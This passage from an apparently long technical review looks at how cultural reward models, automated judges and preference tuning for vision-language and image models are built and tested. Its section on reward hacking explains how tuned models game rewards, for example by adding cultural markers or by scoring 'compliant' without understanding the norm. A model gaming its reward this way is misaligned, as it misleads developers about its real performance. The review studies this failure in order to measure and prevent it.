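| RM-R1 (7B), as released | 77.8% | 54.6% |
| RM-R1 (7B), retrained on comparable data | 79.2% | 75.5% |
| Think-as-Locals (7B) | 80.4% | 78.8% |
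| Think-as-Locals (32B) | 89.5% | 84.3% |

The trained model scores 16.2 points higher on CARB than the untrained 7B model, but the fairest comparison is with the retrained RM-R1, which is only 3.3 points behind. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the training data, and a smaller part from the method. Retraining raised RM-R1 by 20.9 points on CARB but by only 1.4 on the general benchmark, so the data must be much closer to what CARB tests. Removing the correctness part of the reward hurt accuracy most, while removing the criteria part made the length of the model's answers more erratic.

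The criteria reward measures only whether the criteria make the correct verdict more likely, without checking them against facts about a culture. A false criterion therefore earns a reward if it happens to lead to the correct verdict, and better data alone would not fix this.

### Written criteria for images

With images, this weakness could be worse. If the picture with a sacred fire is also the brighter one, the criterion "a Hindu wedding should be brightly lit" would raise the probability of the correct verdict as much as "there should be a sacred fire". Training on pairs that differ in only one detail would separate the two criteria. Zhou and colleagues tried something close to this by adding 70,000 pairs that contrast the correct image with the most similar wrong image, or the correct prompt with the most similar wrong prompt. Leaving these pairs out lowered accuracy on matching images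 to prompts by 1.6 points. For cultural detail, someone who knows the practice would have to choose which details to change.

Written criteria also work only if the reward model can recognise what they mention. A text answer names the wrong bean, but in a picture it may be just a small patch of colour. A correct list of ingredients is useless if the model can't tell beans from peas.

Results from general judges are mixed. Nayak and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o's written reasons for its scores matched the faults that at least two human raters had explained. Four language models rated the match at 2.19 out of 5 on average, and at 2.37 after GPT-4o received the human guidelines. Training made a larger difference. UnifiedReward, whose training data did not target culture, had a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings of fit to the prompt, compared with 0.17 for the model it was built on.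 These results suggest that an existing judge would have to be trained to use criteria, as in Think-as-Locals, rather than only asked for them.

*Culture in Action* provides more encouraging evidence. It checks images of social activities against written descriptions of what the culture would lead people to expect. Its combined score for alignment, invented content and exaggeration had a 27% higher correlation with human judgements than existing measures. That gain is for the whole score, so it doesn't show how much the descriptions contributed.

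Language models can also supply some of the unstated details. Nayak and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 200 of their worst-performing prompts with objects, family roles and settings that the originals left implicit. The average image score rose from 7.3 to 8.4. However, the scores came from an automated judge that agrees only weakly with people.

The main drawback is the time required. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds per evaluation for LLaVA-Reward and 7.01 seconds for EvalAlign, which writes a long explanation. Scoring 100,000 images one after another would take about ten hours with LLaVA-Reward and eight days with EvalAlign. Chang and Chen's claim of a tenfold speedup is a poor measure of the time explanations add, because the slower model in their comparison, VQAScore, doesn't write any. It uses the probability of one word as its score. LLaVA-score uses the same technique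 and took only 0.26 seconds, so much of VQAScore's delay must come from something other than writing.

A developer could avoid most of the extra computation by generating the criteria once per prompt and reusing them for every image. A fast scalar model could then take them as input in place of Chang and Chen's fixed instruction. The criteria would be "sacred fire, officiating priest" for one prompt and "black beans" for another, and people from the culture could correct them before scoring began. Think-as-Locals generates its criteria from both answers, so it would need retraining to generate them from the prompt alone.

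A reusable list also sets one version of a practice as the standard. Families within the same country may cook a dish or hold a wedding differently, and a reward model that checks every image against the same list would give the less common version a lower score each time. The people who write the list would have to label some items as optional and agree on which ones.

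## Tuning vision-language models on cultural preferences

A developer who uses a reward model only for evaluation can ignore a doubtful score. Tuning builds the reward model's preferences into the vision-language model, which then applies them to prompts that nobody judged.

This makes it more important to know where the preferences came from. They can come from members of the culture, from a general reward model trained on other people's choices, or from another AI model. The three multimodal studies below used general reward models or other AI models. The best evidence about native speakers' judgements comes from text-only research.

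### Preferences supplied by another AI model

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of wine glasses and asks where to buy some as a housewarming gift for a colleague in Iran who likes glassware. The photograph and the question are harmless separately. Together they suggest a gift associated with alcohol, which is illegal there. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Cultural Safety*, use this example to introduce CROSS, a benchmark of 1,284 image-question pairs covering 16 countries and 14 languages. GPT-4o gives each answer a 0 or 1 on four criteria:

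- Awareness: the answer recognises the norm.
- Education: it explains the norm.
- Compliance: it respects the norm.
- Helpfulness: it gives practical, culturally suitable advice.

Qiu and colleagues built their training data from CVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about culturally specific images. GPT-4o extracted a norm from each question, invented a scenario in which someone might break it, and wrote an answer that met all four criteria. For DPO, it also wrote an answer that failed at least one. This produced 1,094 contrastive pairs from countries in the benchmark and 1,152 from other regions.

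The instructions given to GPT-4o, not human judgments, determined which answer in each pair counted as better. The images were left out of training because they were only loosely related to the rewritten questions. Qiu and colleagues then tuned GPT-4o on the pairs it had written and also used it to grade the results.

The table shows the effect of DPO with pairs from the countries the benchmark covers. The norms come from two text datasets, CASA and SafeWorld, and SafeWorld's norms can be specific to a region within a country.

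| Criterion | CASA norms, before | After DPO | SafeWorld norms, before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 20.3% | 46.2% | 6.7% | 19.3% |
| Education | 2.1% | 5.2% | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| Compliance | 25.6% | 46.8% | 7.1% | 18.5% |
| Helpfulness | 21.7% | 45.3% | 6.7% | 16.3% |

Explanations remained rare, although every preferred answer in the training data was supposed to include one. Across both sets of pairs, DPO improved the scores by 3 to 28 points, compared with 37 to 60 for supervised tuning on the preferred answers alone.

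Qiu and colleagues argue that DPO makes up for its smaller gains by preserving the model's general abilities. Their results support this for only one of the two datasets. With data from the benchmark's countries, DPO lowered accuracy on MMMU, a test of image questions in many academic subjects, by 1.1 points, compared with 5.6 for supervised tuning. With data from other regions, both methods lowered it by 2.2 points, and they also lost almost the same amount on a second general test.

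One of the four types of flawed answers, used alone, raised compliance with the CASA norms to 58.5%, more than the mixture did, but lowered MMMU accuracy by 6.9 points.

CROSS may overstate the gains from both methods because all its questions involve a possible violation, as do the training scenarios. A model that learned to look for a cultural problem in every question would score well, and the benchmark would not reveal its needless warnings. An answer must identify the right norm to score for awareness, but a model can sometimes guess the norm without the photograph. For example, a warning about alcohol is a reasonable guess if the question mentions Iran and a gift of glassware.

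Some tasks have no written norm to check an answer against. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Humorous Captioning*, trained a model to write a funny caption for an image in either a "Western" or an "Eastern" cultural context. Their method, CuHAlign, starts with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and has three stages:

1. The model imitates 3,000 captions written for the Western context.
2. It writes eight captions for an image, and an automated judge ranks them together with a reference caption. Those ranked above the reference earn a positive reward, and those below it earn a negative one.
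3. It imitates another 1,000 captions, 80% of them for the Eastern context. The rest are Western examples that help it retain what it has learned.

If the judge ranks the reference fourth, for example, three captions earn positive rewards and five earn negative ones. AI models also drafted the reference captions, and people only spot-checked them. People from the target cultures therefore had little direct influence on what counted as a good joke.

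The second stage includes a constraint against reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores without doing what the developers wanted. Xu and colleagues collected examples of known faults and averaged their vector representations to get a prototype **p** for each type of fault. If **g** represents a new caption, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{deg}} = \max\big(0,\; \cos(\mathbf{g},\mathbf{p}) - m\big)$$

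The cosine measures how similar the caption is to the prototype, and *m* is the highest similarity that is not penalized. If *m* is 0.6, a similarity of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.2, and a similarity of 0.5 gives none.

The table shows how average scores out of 10 changed as Xu and colleagues added each part of the training. Cultural fit measures whether a caption draws naturally on the target context.

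| Training so far | Western fit | Western humour | Eastern fit | Eastern humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.49 | 6.41 | 5.22 | 6.63 |
| Western captions | 6.13 | 6.25 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
| Judge's rankings | 6.59 | 6.47 | 5.40 | 5.97 |
| Hacking constraint | 6.62 | 6.65 | 5.43 | 5.97 |
| Eastern captions | 6.63 | 6.67 | 6.30 | 6.68 |

The judge's rankings improved cultural fit by 0.46 points in the Western context but by only 0.15 in the Eastern one. Most of the Eastern gain came from the last stage, which used example captions and no preferences. Training on Western captions had also made the Eastern captions less funny, and the final model's Eastern captions were barely funnier than the original model's. Preferences learned in one cultural context therefore transferred poorly to the other.

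The constraint raised the Western humour score by 0.18 points and barely changed the other scores in the table. These scores are ratings of caption quality, not counts of hacked captions, so they don't show whether the constraint reduced hacking.

The division into Eastern and Western contexts is also crude. Eastern prompts and captions were in Chinese and Western ones were in English, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to separate the effects of language and culture. An automated judge supplied 80% of the test scores, and people supplied the rest.

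### A general reward model as a filter

A reward model can also influence tuning indirectly, by selecting the data. In *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026) did this to adapt three kinds of model to Southeast Asia. They selected examples from the region, kept those that a reward model scored at 3 or higher, and added translated material. They then tuned each model on the combined data by supervised learning.

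The reward model was chosen by testing four candidates on SEA-VL, a Southeast Asian image dataset with human ratings. Each candidate scored the images in 500 sampled pairs in which people had rated one image higher than the other. The test measured how often the candidate also gave that image the higher score.

| Reward model | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 39.4% |
| HPS v2 | 38.4% |
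| VisionReward-Image | 46.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 44.2% |

All four did worse than random guessing, which Cahyawijaya and colleagues do not discuss. If the pairs were independent, random guessing would score below about 45.6% only one time in 40, so chance is unlikely to explain three of the four results.

Ties may explain UnifiedReward's result, because the test counted a tie as a failure. In a different test, reported in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026), UnifiedReward gave both images the same score in 92 of 202 pairs. ImageReward tied on only seven pairs and HPS v2 on none, so ties probably explain little of their poor performance in the first test.

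The pairing may also have contributed, because the description does not require both images to have the same prompt, and Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable across prompts. But mismatched prompts would normally move agreement towards 50%, not below it. ImageReward and HPS v2 may have consistently given higher scores for something the human raters disliked, such as a polished look, though the test can't confirm this.

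VisionReward-Image's preferences matched people's most often, but Cahyawijaya and colleagues chose UnifiedReward because it scores large batches of images much faster. Speed matters when filtering a large dataset, but a filter whose scores differ from local raters' judgments may remove the examples they would value most. The pairwise test also did not check whether a score of 3 separates good examples from bad ones.

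After tuning, they averaged the weights of the regional model and the original:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \beta\,\theta_{\text{regional}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

This β is the regional model's share of the merged model. It is unrelated to the β in the tuning objective, though merging also keeps a model close to its starting point. For the image generator SDXL, a regional share of 25% raised the average human rating for correctness from 1.49 to 1.57 on a three-level scale, and for naturalness from 1.68 to 1.77. Without merging, the regional model scored 1.43 and 1.56, below the original SDXL, so tuning on the selected data improved ratings only after the researchers restored most of the original model.

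For Gemma-3, which answers questions about images, a regional share of 10% raised average accuracy on Southeast Asian tests from 56.3% to 63.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from one of the three tests. In a separate human evaluation, the merged model's rating rose from 2.09 to 2.22 for Southeast Asian languages, while its global rating fell from 2.54 to 2.42. The ablations on data selection varied the source and amount of training data, so they do not isolate the effect of UnifiedReward's filter.

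### Native speakers' ratings

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences from members of the cultures concerned, but only for text. The dataset has 3,490 questions and about 31,700 responses, mostly written by nine language models. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators rated the responses from 1 to 10 for how well they met native speakers' expectations. The highest- and lowest-rated responses to each question formed a preference pair.

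Additional annotators rated a sample of the responses, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, far higher than in *CulturalFrames*. One likely reason is that Guo and colleagues' annotators compared answers from small and large models, which often differed greatly in quality. Many of the questions also had factual answers.

Guo and colleagues used DPO to tune four language models on this data and compared the results with DPO on general preference datasets. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 10 against a human reference. Native ratings produced a higher score than any general dataset in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The margin over the best general dataset was usually small, with a median of about 0.17 points.

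The general datasets were often, but not always, larger than those of Guo and colleagues, who describe them as having 3 to 17 times as many pairs. That range fits the Arabic datasets and the largest Japanese one, but the largest general Chinese dataset had only about a third more pairs than theirs.

This comparison also changes both the judges and the questions at once. The questions in the general datasets were not chosen for their cultural content. Guo and colleagues' data has another advantage because its training questions came from the same collection as the test questions.

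MAPO, a baseline that takes its preferences from the model itself, is a closer comparison because Guo and colleagues also trained it on their own questions. DPO on native ratings scored higher in 9 of the 12 cases, but by only about 0.12 points on average across all 12. The training methods also differ in other ways, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of native ratings. Running the same DPO procedure on an AI model's ratings of the same responses would show how much native judgement adds.

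DPO also beat supervised tuning on the same cultural data in all 12 cases, the opposite of the result on CROSS. For Gemma2-9B on Japanese questions, supervised tuning lowered the average score from 5.09 to 3.49, while DPO raised it to 5.28. Supervised tuning may have done so well on CROSS because it trained models to imitate answers that GPT-4o had written to meet the same four criteria it later used for grading.

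In both studies, preference tuning helped little when the model lacked the necessary knowledge. Qiu and colleagues applied DPO to InternVL2.5-8B, an open vision-language model, and its compliance with the CASA norms fell from 8.5% to 7.6%. The model had answered only 60% of the CVQA questions correctly, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised Mistral-7B's Japanese score only from 2.34 to 2.35.

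Adding knowledge first makes a larger difference. Further training on Japanese text raised Llama3.1-8B's score from 2.63 to 5.69, and DPO on native ratings then raised it to 6.01. This suggests that an image generator must already be able to draw a dish or ceremony before it can learn from preferences when to do so.

Preferences about other cultures can also help. In a test with equal amounts of data, Llama3.1-8B did best on questions about Chinese or Arab culture when half of its training pairs were about that culture and half were about others. Training only on pairs about other cultures lowered its performance. A developer with few pairs about the target culture may therefore benefit from adding pairs about others, as long as they don't replace the original ones.

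### Survey norms in place of choices

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CultureRL*, replace pairwise choices with answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as religion, family and work. For this text-only method, Zhao and colleagues selected 62 survey questions on which the most common answer differed between countries, then turned each country's most common answer into a written norm.

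During training, the model answers a question and GPT-4o-mini compares its answer with the relevant norms for the target country. An answer scores +1 if it supports at least one norm, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it does neither. This method requires no new human labels, and the norms come from large national samples rather than a handful of annotators.

However, turning the most common answer into a norm hides how much people disagree. If 55% of people in a country think work should come before leisure, a response that agrees earns +1 and one that disagrees earns −1, the same rewards as if 95% thought so. Group Distributional Preference Optimization, described earlier, instead tries to match the split.

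Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model for nine countries. When a single model covered all nine, its average similarity to national survey answers rose from 72.5% before tuning to 82.8%, compared with 79.5% for supervised tuning. The training norms came from the same survey, so the similarity score partly measures how well the model learned those norms.

The content moderation test, which includes detecting hate speech, is more independent. The average score was about six points higher than with supervised tuning, but China accounted for half of that gain, and scores fell for three countries. The survey also covers values rather than what things look like. It could help a model discuss gender roles in a country, but an image generator can't learn from it what belongs on the table at a festival there.

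### Reward hacking through cultural markers

Reward hacking is a well-documented problem in image generation. Hong and colleagues tuned the model Janus-Pro on several rewards and tracked its results on other measures. HPS v2 led to oversaturated images with vivid backgrounds, and a reward based on detecting objects led to simple scenes centred on those objects. All the rewards they tested led to distorted shapes, such as duplicated limbs. Combining two rewards reduced these problems but did not remove them.

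A cultural reward could fail in a similar way. For example, a reward model might learn from pairs in which Polish raters usually preferred images with recognisably Polish details, and give an image 1 point for showing the right food and 0.3 points for each visible cultural marker. For the prompt "a Polish family eating dinner", the generator could then gain 0.3 points by adding a flag to the wall and 0.9 by dressing three people in folk costume. Together, these additions are worth 1.2 points, which is more than the reward for getting the food right.

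Tuning would magnify this preference. At the optimum of the tuning objective, with β = 0.1, a score difference of 0.3 multiplies the likelihood of the image with the flag, relative to the same image without it, by about 20. The training pairs might never have included an ordinary dinner with a flag and three folk costumes, in which case no rater could have objected to one.

Existing ratings could encourage this. Raters for *CulturalFrames* often complained that an image lacked anything specific to their country, while stereotypes were only weakly related to the overall score. A reward model trained on those scores could learn that adding local details helps, but not that too many make an image stereotyped. Chang and Chen trained their cultural reward model on such pairs but did not use it to tune a generator.

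None of the studies cited here measures whether tuning on a cultural reward makes a generator add flags, costumes or similar markers. Hong and colleagues measured general image faults, and Abdel Magid and colleagues measured changes in the apparent race and sexualization of people in images. Both found that optimization can exaggerate features that raise a score. This makes the Polish example plausible but doesn't confirm it.

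CROSS shows how text answers can score well without cultural understanding. Qwen2.5-VL-3B complied with the CASA norms in 25.6% of its English answers, the same rate as GPT-4o, but it recognised the norm in only 2.9%, compared with 20.3% for GPT-4o. Qiu and colleagues found that the model often failed to recognise what was in the picture, so it gave no culturally sensitive advice that could break a norm. Nobody had trained it to do this, but a reward based only on compliance would encourage the same behaviour.

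A second reward can penalise a known fault. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to develop a reward that detects visual distortions. Adding it to HPS v2 raised Janus-Pro's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 on a separate benchmark, but its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. A similar penalty for excessive cultural markers would need labels from people who know the setting, because a flag that is normal at a national celebration may be odd at a family dinner.

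A direct test would be to generate many images from everyday prompts before and after tuning and count the markers in each set. Photographs of similar scenes from the same country would provide a baseline.

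## Testing reward models and automated judges on cultural judgements

Developers usually test a reward model or automated judge by comparing its choices with human labels. If two cultural groups disagree about a pair of images, no single label is correct for both, so the test result depends on whose labels the developer used.

### Accuracy by group

Suppose group G supplies 70% of the labels in a test set and group H supplies 30%. Members of the same group always agree. The two groups agree on 80% of the pairs and have opposite preferences on the other 20%. A model that always follows group G matches every label on the pairs where the groups agree and 70% of the labels on the contested pairs:

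$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.94$$

The model is 94% accurate overall, but it is 100% accurate for group G and 80% accurate for group H. It is wrong about group H's preference on every contested pair. If the developer had kept only the majority label for each pair, the model would score 100%, and the data would not show that group H disagreed.

If a model that gives each image a single score sides with group G on a share *s* of the contested pairs, its accuracies are

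$$A_G = 0.8 + 0.2s, \qquad A_H = 1 - 0.2s, \qquad A_{\text{all}} = 0.86 + 0.08s$$

| Model | All labels | Group G | Group H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows group G | 94% | 100% | 80% |
| Always follows group H | 86% | 80% | 100% |
| Sides with each group equally often | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Knows which group is judging | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The single-score model with the highest overall accuracy ignores group H. A simple average of the two groups' accuracies is 90% for each of the first three models, so it can't separate them. The third has the highest accuracy for the worse-served group. Wu and Bodhwani point out that none of these ways of averaging is right for every purpose, and that the choice should depend on what the developer claims. A developer who claims that a reward model works in two countries needs to report its accuracy separately for each.

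Each figure also needs its sample size. In a test of 500 pairs, only 100 would be contested. If a model matched a group on half of those, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 60%.

### Human agreement and calibration

Members of real groups also disagree with each other, so 80% accuracy for a group is not necessarily poor. Suppose each member independently chooses the group's favourite image with a probability of 0.8. Two members then make the same choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always picks the group's favourite would match a randomly chosen member 80% of the time and the majority of three members about 90% of the time. Agreement between people is therefore a useful reference, but a model can exceed it. A test report should also state whether each label comes from one person or from a vote.

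Calibration compares the model's predicted probabilities with the share of people who make each choice. On the contested pairs in the first example, a pooled model trained on the same mix of labels would give group G's favourite a probability of 0.7. That matches the pooled labels exactly, but it is 30 percentage points off for group G and 70 off for group H. The Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice, would be 0.09 for group G and 0.49 for group H. Predicting 0.5 for every pair would score 0.25, so the pooled model does worse than that for group H.

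Researchers also need to identify contested pairs without mistaking chance splits for group differences. They can use half of the raters to find contested pairs and the other half to score the model. The test should also include uncontested pairs, because a group-conditioned model may exaggerate differences between groups. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking that a model gives nearly the same answers for each group on questions where the groups hardly differ.

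### US and Chinese raters in Jury Duty

In *Jury Duty* (2026), US and Chinese annotators judged the same images, so the researchers could measure an automated judge's errors separately for each group. Their benchmark, VOIR DIRE, has 626 images in pairs, with one American and one Chinese image of the same kind of thing, such as a celebratory meal. The images cover food and drink (294), fashion and people (128), and architecture and symbols (204). Gemini 3 Pro Image generated all the images with matched settings, so the two in a pair should differ mainly in their cultural content.

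Each image comes with a question that asks for an opinion on a scale from 1 to 5. As an example of the kind of disagreement it looks for, the paper says Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China see it as a source of fresh, reliable meals.

The researchers recruited each pool of five annotators, aged 24 to 30, through university-affiliated social media groups. They chose annotators for their familiarity with the culture, although the paper calls them experts. Annotators had to identify with the culture, speak the language and spend at least ten hours a week on the country's social media. They also had to know both cultures well, which probably made the two pools more alike than typical residents of the two countries.

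Agreement within the pools was high, with an alpha of 0.86 for the US pool and 0.74 for the Chinese pool. Between the pools, ratings of the same image differed by 1.77 points on average, and by 2.89 points for Chinese food. Both pools placed the two sets of images clearly on the correct sides of a scale from Chinese to American, so failure to recognise the content does not explain the gap.

Much of the disagreement between the US and Chinese pools was over which culture's images deserved higher ratings. The US pool rated American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones on average, and the Chinese pool rated Chinese images 0.85 points higher than American ones. The correlation between the pools' ratings was −0.12 overall, but it was weakly positive, from 0.04 to 0.39, within smaller parts of the data such as Chinese food. The pools therefore agreed slightly about which images of the same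 kind were better.

The results also don't show how often the two pools would disagree about ordinary images, because the researchers wrote questions that people from the two cultures could plausibly answer differently. They then dropped questions on which both pools gave similar answers in pilots, including one that asked how good a cup of instant noodles looked. Even after this selection, both pools gave 227 images a rating of at least 4 and 39 images a rating of 2 or less. The researchers call the other 360 contested, although their definition includes any image that both pools rated 3.

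### Calibration and orientation failures

Six vision-language models then judged the images. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout came from US developers, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash from Chinese ones. Each model answered every question under ten versions of the prompt. These were in English or Chinese, and most told the model to answer as an American or a Chinese person. Average differences between ratings, in points, were as follows:

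| Comparison | American images | Chinese images |
|---|---|---|
| Automated judges and US pool | 0.87 | 1.83 |
| Automated judges and Chinese pool | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| US pool and Chinese pool | 1.38 | 2.16 |

The judges were slightly closer to the US pool on American images and much closer to the Chinese pool on Chinese images, especially those of food and fashion. The paper attributes this to two failures.

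The judges were poorly calibrated because they rarely used the low end of the scale. Depending on the model, only 6% to 16% of ratings were a 1 or a 2. The US pool gave 213 images a rating of 2 or less, but the models rated those images that low only 10% to 24% of the time.

A judge with this habit can appear to favour a culture even when its scores don't depend on culture. Suppose it gives every image a 4. If the US pool gives a Chinese meal a 2 and the Chinese pool gives it a 4, the judge matches the Chinese pool exactly and is two points away from the US pool. If the Chinese pool gives an American meal a 2 and the US pool gives it a 4, the same judge appears to favour the US pool.

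The orientation failure is a tendency to fall back on one culture's norms even after a correction for calibration. To measure it, the paper places each judge's rating on a scale where −1 is the Chinese pool's rating and +1 is the US pool's. On Chinese images, the average position was −0.35. Telling the judges to answer as Americans moved the average only to −0.20. For an image that the US pool rated 2 and the Chinese pool rated 4, the rating would move from 3.35 to 3.20. Llama 4 Scout was the only judge to cross the midpoint, at +0.13.

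The evidence for the orientation failure is weaker, because the correction for calibration was only partial. Even under the American instruction that lowered ratings most, the judges gave a 1 or 2 to only 22–27% of the images that the US pool had rated that low. The remaining tilt could come from the same shortage of low ratings. The judges also tended to agree with whichever pool rated an image higher, as would be expected if they gave too few low ratings.

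Every model's ratings correlated more strongly with the Chinese pool's ratings than with the US pool's. This result does support an orientation failure, because raising all of a judge's ratings by the same amount would not change the correlations. Comparing the models with a judge that always answers 4 would help separate the two failures, since that judge's tilt would come only from calibration.

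Showing the judges examples of human ratings did not help. The researchers added five images to the prompt, one for each point on the scale, rated by one pool or the other. The share of low ratings for Chinese images stayed at or slightly below its original 12.7%, while the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. The average position moved from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44. The results were almost the same whichever pool had rated the examples, so the judges do not seem to have learned either group's standards from them.

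### Developer's country and real photographs

The developer's country had little effect on how closely a judge matched each pool. On Chinese images, models from US developers were on average 1.00 points from the Chinese pool and 1.74 from the US pool. For models from Chinese developers, the figures were 0.88 and 1.92. After controls for image and prompt, judges from US developers tilted about 0.10 points more towards the US pool. The effect was not significant when the researchers measured it with correlations, and three models are too few to represent a country's developers. The Chinese model GLM-5 matched the US pool most closely on American images, with an average error of 0.59.

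To check whether the findings depended on generated images, the researchers collected 60 photographs of concepts from the benchmark and had five annotators per pool rate them. The correlation between the pools' ratings was 0.06, the same as for the matching generated images. On Chinese images, the judges tilted towards the Chinese pool by 0.18 for photographs, compared with 0.44 for generated images. On American photographs, they tilted towards the US pool by 0.39, so on average across all 60 photographs they were slightly closer to the US pool. This casts further doubt on a general preference for Chinese norms, although 30 pairs of photographs are a small sample.

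The study covers two countries and ten young annotators. Its judges rated images one at a time, so it does not measure pairwise accuracy. The two images in each pair share a question, so treating the higher-rated one as preferred would give up to 313 preference pairs per pool. The average ratings suggest the pools would often prefer different images. However, these pairs would mainly test whether a model prefers American or Chinese things. Testing whether it notices a missing sacred fire would require two images of the same ceremony.

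### Automated scores on CulturalFrames

In *CulturalFrames*, people rated only images of their own culture, so the data can show whether an automated score matches local ratings, but not which group's ratings it is closer to when groups disagree. Nayak and colleagues calculated rank correlations between human ratings and several automated scores, including VIEScore, which prompts GPT-4o for a score and a reason for it.

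| Comparison with human ratings | Fit with the prompt | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| UnifiedReward, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| VIEScore with GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Other human raters | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The human figure of 0.38 is not an upper limit here either, so UnifiedReward's 0.31 may be further from the maximum than it looks. The correlation between two raters is low partly because each has personal tastes and makes mistakes. If those are independent between raters, a metric that captured everything the raters had in common would correlate at about 0.62 with one rater (the square root of 0.38) and about 0.80 with the average of three. These formulas are only approximate for rank correlations, but they suggest that UnifiedReward reaches half of the possible correlation or less.

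The other metrics matched people's ratings of prompt fit less closely. TIFA generates questions from the prompt and has a vision-language model answer them about the image. Nayak and colleagues suggest that its correlation was lower because it checks only what the prompt states. CLIPScore did consistently poorly. DeQA is trained to assess image quality, but its scores had almost no correlation with people's quality ratings. Raters often marked an image down because a scene seemed implausible for their country, and a model trained on ordinary quality ratings is unlikely to have learned to detect this.

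HPS v2 predicted overall scores poorly, although it was trained on human preferences. Nayak and colleagues blame the limited range of annotators and prompts in its training data. The way they measured performance may also have contributed, because scores learned from preferences are not comparable across prompts. A correlation across images from many prompts can therefore penalise a model that ranks the images for each prompt correctly. Calculating correlations separately for each prompt would avoid this. Chang and Chen's accuracy of 83.49% on pairs from the same dataset is not comparable with any of these figures, partly because they removed near-ties.

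### Why general preference training helped

UnifiedReward did much better than the model it was built on, although its training did not target culture. Nayak and colleagues did not test the reason. One possibility is that the original model already contained information about what people in a country would expect, and training led it to use that information when scoring. Another is that training made it better at scoring images in general, for example by getting it to use more of the scale or check the prompt more carefully.

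The results fit the second explanation slightly better. The correlation rose by about the same amount for overall score (0.14) and image quality (0.16) as for fit with the prompt. If training had mainly brought out cultural knowledge, the correlation for fit should probably have risen more than the one for quality. Most complaints about fit also involved something the prompt stated, so a model could improve a lot without detecting more of what the prompt left unsaid. Calculating the correlation only for images with implicit faults would help decide between the explanations.

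Better instructions helped much less than training, raising VIEScore's correlation for fit only from 0.30 to 0.32. Four models rated how well VIEScore's written reasons matched people's complaints, and the average was only 2.19 out of 5. One of the four was GPT-4o, which was grading its own explanations, but Nayak and colleagues checked 100 of the ratings by hand and found them consistent. With scores this low, a developer who relies on such explanations to find cultural faults would miss many of the problems that local raters describe.

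### Language and culture

*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges work equally well in many languages, which does not establish whether they understand many cultures. Its benchmark, MM-JudgeBench, has more than 60,000 preference pairs in 25 languages. About half come from VL-RewardBench, an English benchmark of answers about images, and the rest from OpenCQA, a set of questions about charts. Gemini 3 Pro translated the questions and answers from English, and a reviewer checked translations with low automatic quality scores by translating them back.

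The image and the better answer stay the same in every language. In one example, two answers describe a photograph of a dog tied to a bench, and one invents an inscription on the bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the correct answer in English but preferred the one with the invented inscription when tested in French. This failure to judge consistently across languages does not reflect French preferences about image descriptions.

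On the VL-RewardBench part, GPT-5 was right 81.3% of the time on average, and its scores for individual languages ranged from 80.6% to 82.5%. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, averaged 68.8% and varied more across languages.

Laskar and colleagues conclude that cheaper models often do well in English but much worse in other languages. Their results on this part of the benchmark don't support that conclusion for the two weakest commercial models, which did about as poorly in English as they did across all languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 40.2% in English and averaged 40.8% across all languages, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 54.6% in English and averaged 56.4%. Some scores may fall below 50% because the researchers counted as wrong any answer their script could not read.

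*Jury Duty* varied language and culture separately. Switching the prompt between English and Chinese changed the judges' correlations with the human pools by less than 0.06. Telling the judges to answer as an American or a Chinese person had a larger effect, so translating a prompt is a poor substitute for specifying whose judgement the answer should reflect.

A translated benchmark also can't measure how preferences differ between countries that share a language. MM-JudgeBench has one Spanish version for both Spain and Mexico, and its labels come from the English original. To make it a test of culture, researchers could ask people in each country which of the translated answers they prefer. Many labels would probably stay the same, since an answer that invents an inscription is wrong in every country. Labels for descriptions of food, clothing or ceremonies might change more often, but the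 benchmark would need more images of those.

### Critiques of Chinese and Western art

An automated judge may also treat cultures unequally when it scores text about images. In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write critiques of 294 artworks from Chinese, Western, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian traditions. Claude Opus 4.5 compared each critique with an expert's and scored it from 1 to 5 on coverage, cultural alignment, depth, accuracy and writing quality. A critique of a Shen Zhou painting that offered only generic praise scored 2.45, while a critique of a Wang Jian landscape that named the brushstrokes and placed them in a historical tradition scored 4.80.

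Critiques of Chinese art scored 0.39 points lower on average than critiques of Western art, and 13 of the 15 models scored lower on Chinese art. The gap was 0.40 when Yu and colleagues compared only landscapes. The models may write worse critiques of Chinese art, or the judge may mark those critiques more harshly.

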